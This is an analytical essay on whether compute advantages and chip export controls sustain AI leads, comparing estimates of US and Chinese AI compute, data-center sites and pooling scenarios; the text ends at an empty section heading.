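# Compute advantages and chip export controls as sources of lasting AI leads

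## The claim that a compute lead lasts, and the terms it needs

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialized chips. According to an influential argument in AI policy, whoever has the most compute will stay ahead. A rival can adopt a new training method within weeks of reading about it or hiring someone who knows it, but it cannot copy a hundred thousand chips or the factory that makes them. So even if every idea in the field spread freely, the country or company with more chips would keep building better models than its followers.

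Ben Buchanan, a scholar who later advised the Biden White House, made an early version of the argument in 2020, when he named data, algorithms and compute the "AI triad". According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of the idea, he thought compute offered the United States a uniquely durable advantage because advanced chip production is concentrated and chips are goods that cross borders. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues contrast chips, which are physical objects that their makers can withhold, with data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to share and non-rivalrous (one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else).

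Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of Claude, goes further, claiming that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and that better algorithms make the overall lead last. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose chip supply it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

In Buchanan's version of the claim, a compute lead lasts as long as followers cannot get chips. Anthropic's version adds that the lead reinforces itself, because chips allow experiments that produce better methods. This requires much more to be true. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) similarly distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from self-reinforcing advantages.

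### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. AI models consist of billions of numbers, and training and running them consist largely of this kind of arithmetic. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips. Each current chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a running microwave oven.

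Developers divide their chips among training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, over weeks or months, until it performs well on the training data. Experiments are runs, mostly smaller, that developers use to find out which methods are worth trying at full scale. Inference is running a finished model, either for customers or for the developer's own research.

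The final training run of a released model takes a small share of R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. They estimate the share at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. OpenAI's R&D figure excludes inference, which cost the company another $1.8 billion that year, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI.

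Both sides of the dispute can cite these proportions. A company with a large budget for experiments could use its compute to find better ideas. But a follower that already knows which experiments worked can skip most of the others and reproduce the result for much less. If followers do this, final runs should take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu say three companies are too few to settle the question.

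Chips also go out of date. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024, which is roughly 2.5-fold growth a year. It is therefore important to separate an actor's compute stock (all its working chips) from the flow of new chips it receives. With steady growth at that rate, chips from the last twelve months make up about 60% of the stock.

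Suppose a leader has 10 units of compute and a follower has 1. The leader's stock grows 2.5 times a year, and the follower suddenly gets to buy as many new chips as the leader does. After one year the leader has 25 units and the follower has 16, so the compute ratio (the leader's compute divided by the follower's) has dropped from 10 to about 1.6. While the market grows this fast, chips already in hand do little to protect a lead, which depends on the follower remaining unable to get new ones.

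### Measuring compute and what it buys

Because chips differ in speed, analysts use a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of one H100's. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) bases the unit on peak 8-bit operations per second. By its figures, Amazon's Trainium2 counts for about two-thirds of an H100e and Huawei's Ascend 910C for a little over three-quarters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100e.

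The unit covers only peak arithmetic and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of the group's findings, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two stocks of chips with the same H100e total can therefore differ greatly in how much work they do for users.

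Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, reached in 2012. By 2019, the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Efficiency improved at different rates on other tasks, with a 61-fold gain in three years in machine translation. This method can only track progress on capabilities that already exist, and Hernandez and Brown suspected that the advances that first make a capability possible are the larger part of algorithmic progress.

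Effective compute combines the two quantities by multiplication:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain, and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. By that estimate, a developer still using 2012 methods would have needed 7.5 million times the 2012 compute to reach 2018 results. They called this part of their work speculative.

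To see why the multiplication matters, suppose a leader trains on 100,000 H100e and a follower on 20,000, for the same number of weeks and at first with the same methods. The follower then finds a technique that halves the compute needed for a given result, and the leader adopts it some time later.

| | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same methods | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5 |
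| Only the follower has the new technique | 100,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| Both have it | 200,000 | 40,000 | 5 |

The follower ends up able to do things it could not do before, and exactly as far behind in relative terms.

### Where chips come from, and what a government can stop

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips. Designing one takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Most designers own no chip factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. Epoch AI calls HBM perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. TSMC and the memory makers depend on toolmakers, above all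 the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns. Finally, data centers need buildings, cooling and electricity before they can use the chips, and the slowest of all these steps limits how fast output can grow.

Export controls require sellers to get a government license, which is often refused, before selling specified chips, tools or services abroad. The American controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations (*Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). Since October 2022 they have covered advanced AI chips bound for China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes their aim as constraining military and commercial advances by potential adversaries.

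### Takeoff

Some of those who care most about compute expect a takeoff, or intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do most AI research and progress becomes much faster. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops by how long each cycle takes. AI that improves AI software has to wait about three months for a new model to be trained. AI that improves chip designs has to wait many months for factories to produce the new chips in quantity, and AI that builds more chip factories has to wait years. If the software loop alone is strong enough, capabilities could advance a long way on existing chips, and power would go to the owners of those chips and of the algorithms. A short time lead (the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability) could then matter far more than it does today. At ten times the current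 pace, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, that every month would also matter for safety, because a tight race leaves no room for caution. But a follower who keeps learning the leader's methods speeds up too, so the lead may shrink when measured in months.

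### The argument in six premises

1. **The gap is large where it counts.** Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Whether national totals are the right thing to count is another matter. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from a Washington think tank, argues that the decisive factor is whether China can centralize enough of what it has.

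2. **More compute yields more capability.** Sastry and colleagues note that general performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute. The premise needs something stronger, namely that a realistic compute ratio buys a capability gap large enough to care about.

3. **Shared efficiency gains do not cancel the gap.** This is the last row of the table. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) defends it on the ground that advances which make old capabilities cheaper typically also help to train larger models. It fails if the leader is slow to learn the follower's techniques, or if those techniques work less well at large scale.

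4. **Compute limits progress even when AI does the research.** AI researchers need chips to run on and chips to test their ideas with. In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027* models a research workforce that grows a thousandfold and matches the best humans, and finds that progress speeds up only 25-fold. That figure is the output of a model, and nobody has yet observed anything like it.

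5. **Followers cannot buy or build chips quickly.** If they can, a tenfold lead in stock could mostly vanish within about a year, as the example above showed.

6. **Controls keep the gap open during the period that matters.** RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes controls as a cost that slows China down rather than an absolute barrier. The premise also depends on dates. AI Futures Project expects the crucial period in 2027 and 2028, and large numbers of Chinese-made chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre. It concedes that if the intelligence explosion comes only in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position.

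If the first five premises are true, the lead will last whatever its cause. Only the sixth supports export controls, and someone could accept the other five and reject it. Anthropic lists the inventiveness of American and allied companies as the first reason for the compute gap and government policy as the second. AI Futures Project cites public reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. The controls may have reduced that spending, but part of the gap would probably remain if the United States lifted them.

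### The rival view

Opponents argue that efficiency gains narrow the gap and that controls speed up the follower's own industry. John Villasenor made this case for the Brookings Institution in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. In a passage that IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* quotes, he wrote that "scarcity fosters innovation." He argued that the controls push Chinese companies toward training methods that need little compute, and that once China makes its own leading chips, which he considers inevitable, it will have both the methods and the chips. Chip sellers have a financial stake in this view. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a report that export restrictions would cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

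IAPS replies that extra compute has helped on every margin anyone has discovered, and that no company working toward advanced AI has ever had enough. That is a fair answer to the idea that scarcity is an advantage, but it does less to explain why Chinese models have stayed so close. Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months", which looks small beside the difference in chips. It says Chinese developers smuggle chips, rent them in foreign data centers, and use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. If that is right, the remedy is stricter enforcement, but if Chinese efficiency explains most of the narrow gap, premise 3 is doubtful.

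Anthropic responds to the charge that export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking by pointing out that Beijing launched its big semiconductor programs years before the controls began. So the controls did not create China's ambition to make its own chips, but they may still have given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

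## How much AI compute each country holds

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, and nobody has a full list of where the chips went, so every national total is an estimate. Most estimates draw on three Epoch AI datasets, which cover sales, owners and imports. The shares quoted earlier, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, include the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a summary of the group's findings. By those figures, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. But in April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, and other estimates of China's share go as high as 15%. The estimates differ mostly because they include different things.

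### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI takes each company's quarterly revenue from AI chips, uses remarks on earnings calls to help divide it among chip models, and divides each model's share by its average price to estimate the number sold. It then converts these numbers to H100 equivalents (H100e). For example, a designer with $20 billion in revenue from a $40,000 chip sold 500,000 chips. If each chip does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, those sales equal 1.25 million H100e. Epoch AI checks its estimates against Nvidia's disclosure that it shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million chips from the next generation, Blackwell, through October 2025.

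The evidence for the other designers is thinner. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, so Epoch AI works from Broadcom's earnings. For Amazon, it counts the chips in two very large data centers and assumes they hold about half the total. For Huawei, You and colleagues had to choose among outside analysts, whose figures for 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry). They preferred the higher figure because it was much more detailed, and because the Commerce Department may have counted only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain. The choice changes China's share of world compute by about two percentage points, which is a lot when that share may be only five percent. Most of the dataset's 90% confidence ranges span a factor of about two.

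Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then divides these chips among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Its "China" category covers the chips that Epoch AI believes went to companies based in mainland China. These are mostly Huawei's Ascend chips and the weakened chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American rules. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at over 70%. The dataset doesn't track who uses the chips or where they are located. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, and Epoch AI counts it under the cloud companies that own it.

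Epoch AI's imports dataset, introduced in October 2026, tracks physical shipments of chips. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the dataset relies mainly on customs records and on the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI adds an estimate of domestic production. The 72% and 10% figures come from this dataset, so they are shares by location.

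Customs records are also hard to interpret because countries can record the same shipment differently. If a chip goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import from Taiwan, where the chip was made. Partly for this reason, China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, SemiAnalysis, 2026). Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A customs count may therefore include some smuggled chips and miss others, depending on which country's records the analyst uses. The same customs code also covers both AI servers and ordinary ones, so analysts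 have to infer from prices which shipments contained AI chips.

Analysts can also count data centers, but this gives only a partial check. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sixty-odd largest sites on Epoch AI's list together have about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, and that three of them are Chinese. That count probably understates China's position. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on large clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

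### Why the Chinese share runs from 5% to 15%

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide. It breaks the Chinese total down by source, and adding these components one at a time reproduces most of the published range.

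| Chips included | H100e added | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | 0.20 million | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row covers roughly what Epoch AI counts in its owners dataset, and the share is nearly the same. ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch AI, so the match is not independent confirmation. The third row covers all compute physically in China, and its 9% is close to the 10% that Epoch AI gets from customs records. It would also be 10% with the higher smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

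Rented capacity is the largest component and the least certain. ChinaTalk estimates it at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, and the four big American cloud providers would not tell the newsletter how much of their compute serves Chinese firms. Much of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. An American rule of November 2026 closes the loophole that allowed this renting, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy. The figure in the last row may therefore fall.

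An assessment of whether Chinese developers can train a strong model this year should include the chips they rent abroad. Other governments could cut off access to those chips in a confrontation, so an estimate of what China would still have then should leave them out but include smuggled chips, which are already in the country.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute also depends on how one counts the American side. Counting by location gives about 7. Comparing what the five big American companies own with what all Chinese companies own gives about 14. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is, and gets about 6. Under this method, a chip in Texas that a Chinese company rents counts on both sides.

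For a second ChinaTalk estimate, Nick Corvino worked from demand instead, estimating how much compute China would need to train and serve its models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is more interesting because the two analysts compared results only afterwards, but some of it is probably luck, since ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude.

Mismatched dates can distort a country's share as much as differing definitions do. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Liang's figures imply that it reached about 44 million H100e by July 2026. Dividing ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, which covers chips acquired through 2025, by that later total gives 6% instead of 14%, because the two numbers are half a year apart.

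That leaves about 18% of compute since 2022 for all other countries together, a quarter of the American share. They control less than this, because American cloud companies often build data centers abroad and Chinese firms rent capacity outside China. That rented capacity equals about 5% of the world's compute, although some of it is in the United States. By ownership, the five American companies and China account for about 76%. The remaining 24% includes smaller American firms and every buyer in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia.

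### Why counting chips misleads

CSIS used SemiAnalysis data to project that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips made for AI work) and China 4.6 million. The ratio of about 3 to 1 is less than half the ratio in Epoch AI's import data. CSIS noted that the gap in compute would be larger because American chips are faster, but its headline number doesn't account for chip speed.

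The difference is large because most of the Chinese total consisted of weak chips. About 1.9 million were the H20 and a similar model, which Nvidia designed for China after Washington tightened the rules in 2023. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak arithmetic speed. Another 1.9 million were Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, which have about a third and three-quarters of an H100's speed, respectively. ChinaTalk's figures for the same chip families average about 0.36 H100e per chip. At that rate, China's 4.6 million chips come to about 1.7 million H100e. 何 reports that Epoch AI put the American share at about 75% at the end of 2025, or some 15 million H100e, which is roughly one H100e per American chip. The ratio of American to Chinese totals therefore rises from 3 to about 9.

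The projection probably also overstated the number of Chinese chips. ChinaTalk's totals for the H20 and Ascend families add up to 3 million chips, but H20 sales stopped in April 2025 at about 1.5 million, and Huawei had produced about 1.25 million Ascends by the end of that year. 何 reports the same distortion in the newer customs data, where China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power.

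### Which way the ratio is moving

The shares above measure all the compute each country holds, but at present growth rates they soon come to reflect each country's share of new chips. If China held 10% of the world's compute and received 4% of the new chips during a year in which the world total grew 3.3-fold, its share would fall below 6% by the end of that year.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that the gap is widening. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何, compared with 72% over the whole period. (The 75% estimate for the end of 2025 predates the customs dataset, so the 72% figure does not show a decline.) The share of compute that Chinese companies own has also fallen over time. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Google's chips add to the American total, and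 Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter alone.

This evidence is weaker for chips that Chinese firms can use without owning or can buy illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025, so it grew at least as fast as the market. SemiAnalysis now says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure covers the data centers' total power draw, it would mean around 750,000 current chips, possibly well over a million H100 equivalents.

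China's compute also depends on which chips Beijing allows in. About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in late November 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Washington had allowed H200 sales, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the stockpile equals about a third of all the compute ChinaTalk estimates is inside China. If Beijing lets the chips in, China's new supply for 2026 will be much larger than Huawei's output alone, though 600,000 H100e is still small beside Nvidia's 23 million.

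The ratio has therefore probably risen in 2026 for chips that companies own, but it is less certain whether it has risen for all the compute Chinese firms can access. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, its future path depends heavily on US policy. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute through American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to between 3 and 5 by 2030. With strict enforcement and no more H200 licenses, it reaches 12 in 2027 and is between 5 and 17 by 2030, depending on how fast China's own chip production grows.

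### What H100e leaves out

H100e measures only peak arithmetic, so it does not account for time that processors lose to bad software or waiting for data. The resulting errors do not all favor the same country.

H100e undercounts China most on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processor. A model that writes text must repeatedly read its stored numbers from memory, so bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Nvidia's H20 is weak at arithmetic but has very fast memory. It counts as only 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. Among the newest chips, Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but its memory is only twice as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the two may be level on bandwidth per dollar of chip price. However, only a minority of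 Huawei's chips in 2026 are 950DTs, and half are a version with much slower memory.

Networking is harder to score. Nvidia sold China the H800 to get around the first export rules. It has the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Counting it as one full H100e overstates its value for large training runs, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. The H100e count understates Huawei's systems, which connect 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in a comparable Nvidia rack, and so partly make up for each chip's weakness.

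The United States has an advantage in software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further short of their H100e figures in real use than Nvidia's do, but does not give a percentage. The H100e figure for the Ascend 910C is partly a guess, because Huawei has not published the chip's 8-bit speed and You and colleagues assumed it was twice the 16-bit speed.

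A rough calculation shows how much these omissions could matter. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 15 million H100e and China had about 1.8 million, counting only chips inside the country, a ratio of 8. If each H20 counts as a full H100, which is reasonable for inference, the Chinese total rises to 3.1 million and the ratio falls to about 5. The American total changes little because Nvidia's Blackwell chips improved on the H100 by similar factors in bandwidth and arithmetic. If the H20 keeps its low rating and Chinese-made chips deliver only half their specified speed, the Chinese total falls to 1.4 million and the ratio rises to 11. The factor of one half is only an illustration, and ChinaTalk calls the real quality of Huawei's chips and software an open question. The American lead is probably smaller for running models than for training them, but it is large in both cases.

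H100e totals also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI counts most chips when the seller books the revenue, which can be weeks or months before they run in a data center. If the delay averages three months, about a quarter of all chips ever sold are not yet working. This changes the ratio only if one country installs chips faster than the other. Smuggled chips may also be less useful, because Nvidia would not service large clusters of them when they break. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use rented foreign chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances is slow. That seems too pessimistic, since a developer can keep the whole run in one foreign data center and send home only the finished model.

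## National totals and the largest single project

A country's AI chips belong to many companies, which compete with each other and use much of their compute for things other than frontier AI. Meta, for instance, needs a large share of its chips to choose the ads and posts that Instagram users see. But a new capability first appears in one developer's model, and that developer is limited by the chips it controls. If a country with a small total put most of its chips into one project, it could therefore come much closer to the leader than one would expect from the national totals.

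Three quantities are therefore worth comparing. The national stock is all the AI chips in a country. A developer's usable compute is all the computing power it can devote to research, training and serving customers, whether it owns or rents the chips. The largest connected site is the biggest group of neighboring buildings whose chips can exchange data fast enough to work together on a single training run.

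| Measure, in H100e | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| National stock, end of 2025 | 15 million | 1.8 million | 8 |
| Largest developer's usable compute, end of 2025 | 1.74 million (OpenAI) | 0.3 to 0.7 million (a guess) | 2.5 to 6 |
| Largest site with a public estimate, November 2026 | 1.48 million (Colossus 2) | 0.08 million (Horinger) | 18 |

### Who uses the chips

The five big American owners held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But much of that compute serves other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, probably gets less than half of Google's compute, because about half goes to the company's cloud business.

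Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best public estimates of how much compute AI developers use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The range for Google DeepMind is 1 to 2.5 million, so it may well have had more than OpenAI.

OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that the power capacity of the data centers it uses grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI converts that power into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives nearly the same figure, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much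 capacity it thought Anthropic had, and OpenAI had an incentive to understate Anthropic's capacity.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If installation took three months, about 16 million H100e were running by then, and OpenAI had 11% of them. The five developers together had about 38%. Even these figures overstate the compute the developers could use to reach new capabilities, since about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users.

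The compute held by China's largest developer is much harder to estimate, because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) so far covers only American companies. AI Futures Project put DeepSeek at barely 1% of world compute, but China's big internet companies have more. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the compute study behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together owned about 9%.

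If those four had split all Chinese compute equally at the end of 2025, each would have had about 0.3 million H100e counting only legal imports and Huawei's chips, or 0.7 million counting everything in ChinaTalk's estimate, including smuggled and rented chips. The table's rough guess is based on this equal split. A very uneven split would put the largest Chinese developer closer to OpenAI.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

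Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that this is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, based on the August figure of 1.11 million H100e in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Colossus 2 has grown to 1.48 million H100e in Epoch AI's latest ranking, so Horinger's 81,000 is now about 5.5% of its capacity.

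Colossus 2 also grew much faster than Horinger. Land clearing for Colossus 2 began in February 2025, next to an existing building, and 278,000 H100e were running less than eight months later. Horinger took 20 months to go from land clearing to a first working building with 19,000 H100e. Horinger's Ascend chips also need about 2.5 times as much power for the same peak arithmetic.

The 7% calls for some caution. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-tool company Cursor all use Colossus 2, so a fairer comparison may be the Abilene campus in Texas, where Oracle has about 1.02 million H100e for OpenAI. Horinger has 8% of that. Epoch AI also counts neighboring buildings as one site whether or not a fast network joins them, so a site's largest connected cluster could be smaller than its total. Horinger's AI buildings, for example, stand in two separate zones.

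China may also have a larger site. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. At Horinger's power efficiency, a gigawatt of computing equipment would provide nearly half a million H100e, about a third of Colossus 2's capacity.

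Estimates of computing capacity at Chinese sites can change a lot when analysts learn which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lowered the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, although the power estimate hardly changed. Epoch AI had assumed that the site used Ascend 910Cs, but now thinks it has three kinds of Ascend chip and many Nvidia H20s, which are slow at arithmetic.

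### How a country far behind could still compete

In the CSIS paper on the compute gap, Barath Harithas argues that focusing on the national total "misidentifies the decisive factor." He thinks it matters more whether China can gather enough chips for at least one of its labs to match the best American labs. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a country needs enough weapons but not as many as its rival. When he wrote, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, or roughly 2% of the 4.6 million he projected for China. He thought China could already build clusters of that size and possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips and beyond.

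CSIS also published a caveat from the argument's proponent. If current trends continue, training one frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030, and a country that has pieced together its supply from smuggled chips, downgraded imports and domestic production will no longer have enough.

The compute needed to compete has risen quickly. Horinger had about 112,000 chips in August 2026, so China can build a site with as many chips as the American record-holder Harithas had in mind. But Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and by August 2026 it was more than ten times its level two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest training run will use about 2.5 million H100e by around 2027. That is nearly as much as all the compute ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms could use at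 the end of 2025.

A rising minimum doesn't by itself exclude China, because the world's total compute has also been doubling about every seven months. If China held a steady 10% of the total, it could meet the minimum each year by pooling the same fraction of its chips. Harithas's limit therefore takes effect only if China's share of world compute falls or the leading projects' share rises. Both seem to be happening, since Huawei's output in 2026 is tiny next to Nvidia's, and OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled.

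### The AI Futures Project's calculation

A 2025 scenario by AI Futures Project gives the United States 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. In the scenario, China starts concentrating its compute in 2026 and soon has 10% of the world total in a single national project. American compute stays divided among companies, and the leading one has 15% to 20% of the world total, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

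In general:

project ratio = national ratio × (leading project's share of its country's compute ÷ rival project's share of its country's compute)

In the scenario, the American leader has 20% to 27% of American compute, while the Chinese project has 67% of Chinese compute. The United States has five times as much compute as China, but this ratio shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 when the comparison is between the two projects.

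The table below repeats the calculation with newer numbers and the same assumption that China pools two-thirds of its compute. It also assumes that Chinese companies install chips about as quickly as American ones.

| Basis for China's share | China's share of world compute | Pooled Chinese project | Leading US developer | Project ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project scenario | 15% | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2 |
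| Chips in China (Epoch AI) | 10% | 6.7% | 10–15% | 1.5–2.3 |
| The same plus chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 14% | 9.3% | 10–15% | 1.1–1.6 |
| Chips owned by Chinese companies (Epoch AI) | 5% | 3.3% | 10–15% | 3–4.5 |
| Possible position at the end of 2026 | 6% | 4% | 13–20% | 3.3–5 |

With Epoch AI's count of chips in China, the result is almost the same as in the scenario. The national ratio has risen from 5 to about 7, but OpenAI had a smaller share of world compute at the end of 2025 than the leader has in the scenario. The last row assumes that OpenAI's compute quadruples again in 2026 while the world's triples, and that China gets only 4% of new chips. If that is roughly right, pooling would still help China a great deal, but it would no longer bring a Chinese project within a factor of two of OpenAI.

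These ratios all assume that China pools two-thirds of its compute, and each would double if it pooled only one-third. AI Futures Project considers this assumption generous to China, which started far below it. Dean estimated that in late 2024 only about 20% of China's compute went to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people (another passage of the forecast puts it at 40%). Dean forecasts 90% for the end of 2027.

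The calculation may also favor the American side too much, because it counts all of OpenAI's compute, including the half that serves customers. A state project with no customers could use all its compute for research and training. On the second row's numbers, it would have 6.7% of world compute for that purpose, about the same as OpenAI's 5% to 7.5%. OpenAI could respond by cutting off its users, but it would lose a lot of revenue.

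### What stands in the way of pooling

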